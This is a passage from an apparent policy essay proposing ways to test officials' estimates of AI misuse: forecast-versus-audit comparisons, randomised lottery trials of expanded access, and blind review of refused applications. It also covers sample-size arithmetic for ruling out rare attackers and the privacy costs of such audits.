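Officials' survey answers matter less if their estimates are right, which can be tested by comparing their forecasts with what users do. Before a release, the officials and company staff who set the rules would each write down how many accounts per million they expect to attempt specific kinds of misuse under the planned safeguards. An outside body would keep the forecasts. Six months later, independent auditors would draw a random sample of all accounts, including those that no filter had flagged, and review each one's activity without knowing the forecasts. This would give an estimate of how many accounts attempt each kind of misuse, which is missing from companies' published usage data.

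Suppose the officials forecast that 1% of accounts would attempt fraud, and auditors found 20 cases among 20,000 accounts. The estimated rate would be 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.15%. This tenfold overestimate would count strongly against the officials' version of the prevalence claim, while finding 200 cases would support it. A single forecast could be wrong by chance, so the test would need to compare forecasts with results for many kinds of misuse over several releases. Officials who guessed too high nearly every time would be making the same mistake as the disaster officials.

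The auditors should count both successful and failed attempts, and record how much harm each success did and how close each failure came to succeeding. Very harmful successes or near misses from a handful of accounts would support a claim about severity. Six months without such incidents would provide little evidence about the risk of catastrophe, since even people who put that risk at 1% a year expect most years to pass without one.

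The same sample would test the sorting claim. If the company's filters had already caught 18 of the 20 fraudsters and few innocent users, the company could act against individuals. If they had caught only two of the fraudsters, the company would have a better case for restricting the function for everyone.

### Widening access by lottery

An audit shows how people behave under the current rules, but not how they would behave with more access. Companies that run trusted access schemes could test this, because they already have queues of applicants. When a company plans to admit more people than it can process at once, it could choose at random who gets in now and who waits three months. The two groups would be alike on average, so a difference in their behaviour would show the effect of access. Medical researchers use waiting lists in the same way.

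In a trial with 10,000 applicants for a tier of defensive security work, a company could admit half immediately and have the rest wait. If 10 people in each group misused their accounts, wider access would have done no visible harm, and the fear that many applicants are criminals would look wrong. Fifty cases among those admitted, compared with 10 among those waiting, would be a clear warning. Fifteen compared with 10 could easily be chance, so a trial of this size can't detect a small increase. The company should also count the software flaws that each group finds and repairs, because the decision depends on the benefits of access too.

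Testing a severity claim means comparing how much damage the misusers in each group did. If those with the stronger tools did no more damage than those on the waiting list, the tools added little danger in that setting. To test sorting, the company could also admit a random selection of the applicants it had narrowly rejected and monitor them more closely. If they behaved as well as the people it had accepted, its criteria were excluding people without identifying the dangerous ones.

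Someone planning a crime may not apply if applying requires a passport, and people who know the company is watching may behave better than usual. A good result would therefore justify admitting more applicants, but it would not show that the company could safely stop requiring applications.

### Reviewing refusals and flagged accounts

Companies could also let outsiders check past decisions. Independent reviewers would receive a mixture of refused applications, accepted applications, flagged accounts and ordinary accounts, without the company's verdicts. They would see only what the company knew when it decided, because anybody who knows that a user later killed someone will find warning signs in the record. For the same reason, the mixture would need to include accounts that looked just as worrying but whose owners later did nothing violent.

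If the reviewers cleared nearly everyone the company had rejected, the company would have been overestimating malice, at least among those applicants. It would count against the sorting claim if the reviewers agreed with one another and their judgements predicted later behaviour, and support it if they often disagreed or did no better than chance. The reviewers could also judge what each refused answer would have added beyond a textbook or a search engine. If most would have added nothing, the severity claim would be weaker for those requests.

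Research on mass shooters suggests that it may be possible to distinguish dangerous people from harmless ones. Peterson and Densley report that most shooters showed warning signs, such as withdrawal or suicidal thoughts, and that shooters rarely act without revealing their intentions beforehand. But these studies, like the Tumbler Ridge case, start with people who became killers, so they don't show how many others had the same signs and never hurt anyone.

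### How many users it takes to rule out one attacker

Suppose auditors examine n randomly chosen users and find none with a particular harmful intention. The true share of users with that intention, p, could still be above zero, because a sample can miss a rare group. The chance that the sample includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when np is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

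| Rate to rule out | Users to observe without finding a case | A rate of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | The fraud rate in the audit example |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | Bostrom's guess at the minimum share who would cause mass destruction |
| 1 in 3.3 million a year | 10 million for a year | Righetti's central figure for biologists |
| 1 in 100 million a year | 300 million for a year | Righetti's central figure for the general public |

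An audit can therefore test claims about common misuse quite easily. If an official believes that one user in 100 is a fraudster, a sample of 300 users with no fraudsters is enough to reject the belief. Testing claims about the rarest attackers can require a sample larger than the whole population of interest. For example, there aren't 10 million people with doctorates in laboratory biology to observe.

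The figure of 3 million is optimistic because the rule assumes auditors would recognise every dangerous user they reviewed. If they recognised only one in ten, they would need to review 30 million users. Someone planning a massacre may use a chatbot for recipes and homework and never mention the plan, in which case no number of conversations would reveal it. At ten minutes per user, reviewing 3 million people would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of full-time work. An AI model could do most of the reading, but if it wrongly flagged one user in 10,000, investigators would have 300 false suspects to clear.

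Even a successful audit would leave the rate uncertain. If auditors found no would-be killers among 3 million users, they could rule out any rate above one in a million, but a service with a billion users could still have almost 1,000. If they found three, the plausible rate would run from about 0.2 to 2.9 per million, a fourteenfold range.

An audit can't rule out the rarest attackers, and an official who says that one user in a million is a would-be mass murderer can't have got that number by observing users.

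### Privacy and safety objections

In a random audit, strangers read the private conversations of people who aren't suspected of anything. Asking for consent would help, but abusers would be the most likely to refuse, so the estimate would be too low. The intrusion can be small if the audit measures only common misuse. A sample of 20,000 from 100 million users would include one person in 5,000. Software could remove names before anyone read the conversations, reviewers could work on machines that don't allow copying, and the company could publish only totals. There is good reason not to attempt an audit large enough to look for the rarest attackers, because it would come much closer to the mass surveillance that Bostrom describes and would be unlikely to produce a useful answer.

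Reviewers may also find someone who seems about to hurt another person. The company would need to decide beforehand when reviewers must call the police, and tell users what the rule is. It would be wrong to promise complete confidentiality, but if the threshold for reporting were low, the study would become a search for suspects among harmless people.

Companies might refuse an audit because it could uncover abuse they had missed, which lawyers could then use against them, and officials might refuse to put forecasts in writing because the forecasts could embarrass them. Forecasters might also guess high to protect themselves, so the scoring should penalise overestimates as well as underestimates. Published results should give rates of misuse without explaining how auditors found it, so that abusers don't learn how to hide it.

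The lottery raises the hardest safety question because it gives some people a tool they might use to cause harm. It is defensible for work such as analysing malware, where the company can watch for misuse, close accounts and stop the trial if cases rise. It would be reckless for detailed help with making a pandemic virus, where one mistake could do more harm than the study could ever justify. Claims that misuse would be severe are strongest for that kind of help, so nobody should run the trial that would be most informative. Officials who restrict such help can still publish how many attackers they assume and why.
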